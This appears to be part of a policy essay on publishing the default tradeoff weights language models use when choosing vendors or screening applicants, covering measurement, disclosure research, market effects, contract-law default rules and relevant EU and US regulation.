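| Task | Choose one of two vendors for a business buyer who has stated no priorities |
| Menu | 400 pairs; price $8,000 to $12,000; 1 to 5 injuries per 100 workers a year; delivery in 2 to 10 days; all varied independently |
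| Estimated weights | $900 extra for one injury fewer; $150 extra for each day saved |
| Uncertainty | 95 per cent intervals of $700 to $1,100 and $90 to $210 |
| Stability | Swapping the order changed 6 per cent of choices; three rewordings gave $650 to $1,300 per injury |
| Prediction | Correct on 88 per cent of 100 new pairs; "always pick the first" was correct on 51 per cent |
| Model version | 4.2, tested without extra instructions; version 4.1 gave $400 per injury |

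Suppose two vendors deliver equally fast, and the safer one has one fewer injury per 100 workers but costs $1,200 more. The entry suggests that the model will pick the cheaper vendor. A manager who would pay $2,000 for that difference in safety now knows she has to state that in her request.

The last row shows her that an update can change the choice of vendor. If the safer vendor costs $600 more, version 4.1 would usually pick the cheaper one and version 4.2 the safer one. Changes of this size are plausible, given how far Gemini's litmus score moved between two versions. Without a notice, a company would see only that its managers had started to hire different vendors.

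Weights also depend on context, which is a serious objection to publishing them. Estimates in the hotel study roughly halved when researchers shortened one description, and coding agents dropped their defaults almost completely when the existing code did things differently. An entry based on three-line vendor profiles may mislead a manager who pastes in 40-page bids. The menu and stability rows let her judge how far to trust the figures. If rewording the profiles changes an estimate from positive to negative, the developer should report that the model has no stable weight, which would give her more reason to state her own.

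Developers cannot disclose default weights for every kind of choice, because people bring too many kinds to a general-purpose assistant. They can reasonably start with tasks that involve many decisions or serious consequences, such as hiring and medical choices. Deployers have an easier job. For example, a freelance marketplace that scores every candidate with the same prompt can measure the model's default weights in the setting where it uses them.

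Auditors would need access to the finished product, because a deployer's instructions can change the weights. They should also keep some test options secret, or a developer could train its model to do well on the published ones. An auditor's sources of income can also create a conflict of interest. Amplifying, for instance, measures coding agents from the outside but sells advice to companies that want those agents to choose their products.

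### Whether anyone would read it

Most individual users probably wouldn't read a disclosure of default weights. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement.

Even people who read a disclosure may not act on it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had a preselected answer. The researchers told people about it either before or after they filled in the form, then let them revise their choices. The preselected answer still influenced what people chose. They may have been content with it or may not have thought the decision worth more effort.

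Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. When advisers who earned more from high estimates had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. If a firm earns commission from certain vendors, the people who configure its language model might likewise feel freer to favour those vendors once the firm has published a notice.

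A more hopeful argument is that disclosure puts pressure on the firm even if few customers read it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined what used to be the standard example, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, and found that the evidence did not hold up. Jin and Leslie (2003) had linked the grades, which restaurants had to display starting in 1998, to a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. The result failed partly because a large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across Southern California.

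No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing a language model's default weights changes people's decisions. Evidence from other fields gives little reason to expect that a notice aimed at everyone would have much effect. Disclosure is more likely to help a head of purchasing, who can compare several models once and write a single instruction for all 200 managers. Journalists, consumer groups and researchers could also use the figures, even if most users never read them.

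Readers might trust published weights too much. A figure such as "$900 per injury" can look like the developer's considered view of what safety is worth, when it only describes how the model chose in a test. The developer should explain this next to the figure and give a range.

Publication would also make it harder for a firm to disclaim responsibility for a weight. The weight may have emerged from training without anyone choosing it, but a marketplace that publishes how many points its model deducts from newcomers has to defend the deduction or change it, even if few people read the notice.

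### Effects on vendors and markets

When many buyers rely on the same default, its effects add up. Suppose 1,000 managers choose among vendors A, B and C. As in the earlier example, 60 per cent weight the criteria equally, 30 per cent put price first and 10 per cent put safety first. C gets 600 contracts, A 300 and B 100 if the managers all apply their own weights, but C gets all 1,000 if they all accept a default of equal weights.

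Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. The index is 1 for a monopoly. In this example it rises from 0.46 to 1:

$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46 \qquad\qquad 1^2 + 0^2 + 0^2 = 1$$

Suppose the developer publishes the default, and some of the 400 managers with other priorities respond by stating them, in equal proportion across the two groups. The index falls to about 0.67 if half of them do so, but only to 0.96 if one in 20 does. Disclosure therefore does little to spread out the contracts unless buyers replace the default with their own weights.

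Even a good default can do harm when it is shared. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two employers can each gain by adopting the same accurate ranking but hire worse candidates overall than if both had used their own, less accurate judgement. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the second has to take the next name on the same list, whereas a separate assessment might have found someone the list underrated. Publishing the ranking's weights would not remove this loss, but it would show employers which weights they share.

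Vendors would also read the entry. A vendor that could prevent an injury for less than $900 would have a reason to do so, which is good for everyone. But a vendor with one fewer injury than its rival would learn that it could charge almost $900 more and still win. A buyer who values the difference at $300 would overpay by up to $600. Vendors might also improve their reported figures instead of their safety, for example by moving dangerous work to subcontractors.

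Keeping the default weights secret protects buyers less than it seems to. Anyone with access to a public model can estimate its default weights, and large vendors can most easily afford to do so. Publishing them would give the same information to small vendors and to buyers, and buyers could then state their own weights.

The argument for secrecy is stronger when a company has given its purchasing agent private instructions. Outsiders can't query that agent freely, and a buyer who reveals the most it would pay weakens its negotiating position. The company could disclose the weights to its staff and an auditor but not to suppliers.

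### Gaps in contracts

A model applies some default weights whether or not anyone publishes them. No default is neutral, so publishing one invites disputes over what it should be, and some people will object to disclosure for that reason. How to choose a default is a harder question, and lawyers have long dealt with a similar one.

No contract covers everything, so courts fill the gaps with default rules, which the parties could have replaced by agreeing on something else. The traditional advice was to choose the rule most parties would have wanted, so that they wouldn't have to write it down. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued that it is sometimes better to choose a rule that at least one party dislikes. To avoid this "penalty default", that party has to ask for a different term, which gives the other party or the court information they would otherwise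 lack. The reference work *Contract Law* accordingly distinguishes defaults that most parties should leave in place from ones designed to be replaced.

Under American sales law, a court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract omits one. But if the contract omits the quantity, the court generally won't enforce the contract, because the parties can settle the quantity much more cheaply than a judge can.

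Ayres and Gertner also discuss an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court denied the millers their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect such a loss. Under this rule, a customer who would lose a lot from a delay has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care and charge for it. If carriers were liable for every loss, that customer could stay silent and pay the ordinary price.

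The weights most managers would choose aren't always the least costly default, though using them follows the traditional advice. In the earlier example, recommending C to everyone costs managers $240 on average, and recommending B costs $600. But if recommending C cost each manager who puts safety first more than $4,800 instead of $1,200, with the other losses unchanged, B would be the better default, even though only one manager in ten has those priorities.

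Refusing to rank the vendors until the manager states a priority resembles the rule on missing quantities. It makes the person who knows her priorities reveal them, though it takes an extra message. A lawmaker could also apply a penalty default to the firm that offers the model, because the firm knows more about the model's default weights than its users do. For example, the firm might have to compensate customers for losses caused by a ranking that didn't suit them, unless it had published those weights.

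The analogy has limits. A penalty default works only if the party it is meant to prompt knows about it. A default that silently favoured expensive vendors would just cost people money, so disclosure has to come first. The miller also had a reason to keep quiet, since telling the carrier could raise the price. A manager usually has no reason to hide her priorities from her own assistant, although she might if it belonged to a marketplace that could use them to charge her more. She also may not know how much she would pay for safety, whereas a miller knows what an idle mill costs.

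Contract theory also gives no simple formula for the best default. Ayres later acknowledged, in a reply to the legal scholar Eric Posner, that the best rule can depend on subtle differences in how much it costs the parties to negotiate. Scott places Ayres and Gertner among scholars who favour specific defaults over general ones. For models, specific defaults would mean one for ventilators and another for stationery, each disclosed in a separate entry.

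### Laws that already require an explanation

Several laws already make firms explain how they rank things or people. The table shows what each requires and whether it could apply to a general-purpose assistant.

| Law | What firms must do | Could it reach a general-purpose assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Marketplaces and search engines explain the main ranking parameters and their relative importance | Possibly, when it searches the web |
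| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 7(4a) | Firms that let consumers search the offers of different sellers explain the same things near the results | Yes, if it offers product search and isn't legally a search engine |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms explain the main criteria of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance | Rarely, because it usually replies in private |
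| EU AI Act, rules on hiring | Providers document hiring tools; affected people can ask for an explanation of some decisions | Yes, if a firm offers or adapts it for hiring |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers obtain a yearly bias audit and tell candidates which characteristics the tool uses | Yes, if its output carries enough weight |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employers give notice when they use AI in hiring | Yes |

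None of these laws clearly covers the manager who pastes three quotations into a chat. The first two concern sales to consumers, and nobody has offered the quotations through the assistant or published them on a platform. "Relative importance" is close in meaning to a weight, but a firm can describe it in words without giving an estimate or an error margin.

Article 5 doesn't require firms to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty let others deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A similar exception for default weights would let a developer publish the value its model places on an injury without listing the phrases that sway the model.

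The platform-to-business regulation may be repealed. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, lists repealing it among the changes in a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, but Parliament had not yet adopted one. The regulation stays in force until both agree on a repeal.

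The law firm Kennedys, in *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, notes that the package presents its repeals as consolidation, with the working rules moving to other laws. Letslaw's *Digital Omnibus Regulation* expects platforms to remain under pressure to explain their ranking criteria. The consumer rule exempts search engines, as defined in the platform-to-business regulation, because Article 5 of that regulation already covers them. But if Article 5 were repealed and the exemption remained, an assistant that counts as a search engine could escape both rules. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, identifies a related problem with the Digital Markets Act, which relies on the same definition.

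The consumer directive may also be replaced. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that would take its place and apply directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the substance of the existing provisions on misleading omissions, including the duty to explain search rankings.

The proposal would also add rules for software that can make contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that firms offering such agents would have to provide clear tools for setting the agents' parameters. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. The rules would cover an agent even if the consumer approves each purchase, so they could apply to an assistant that can buy things, though probably not to one that only recommends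 them.

Adjustable settings are a stronger remedy than a notice because the consumer can change the outcome, but they don't replace disclosure. A price limit rules out expensive products but doesn't determine how the agent weighs price against quality below the limit, and many people will never change the initial settings. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the proposal more broadly for leaving too much work to users.

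Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. Under the proposal, breaking one of the new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine firms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

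### Hiring tools

The AI Act classifies systems intended to select job applicants as high-risk. Their providers must write technical documentation that covers what the system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". This is the closest these laws come to requiring a record of weights, but the documentation is for the authorities, not for applicants. An applicant significantly affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

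A general-purpose assistant isn't a hiring tool just because someone could use it as one, but a firm that changes its intended purpose to screening applicants can take on the provider's duties, perhaps without realising it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026, the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*), which delay some of its requirements (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The Commission had proposed postponing the rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

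New York City's law covers a tool only when an employer uses it in certain ways, such as counting its score for more than any other criterion in the decision. Candidates then learn which qualifications and characteristics the tool considers, but not how much each one counts. The law's audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Gemini 2.0 Flash might well pass, because its average scores for freelancers hardly varied with their names, even though some of its weights did.

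Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates published under the law. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered. A duty to disclose default weights would have the same weakness if firms could decide when it applied. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying the duty to something outsiders can check, such as whether a firm uses a model to score or rank applicants at all.
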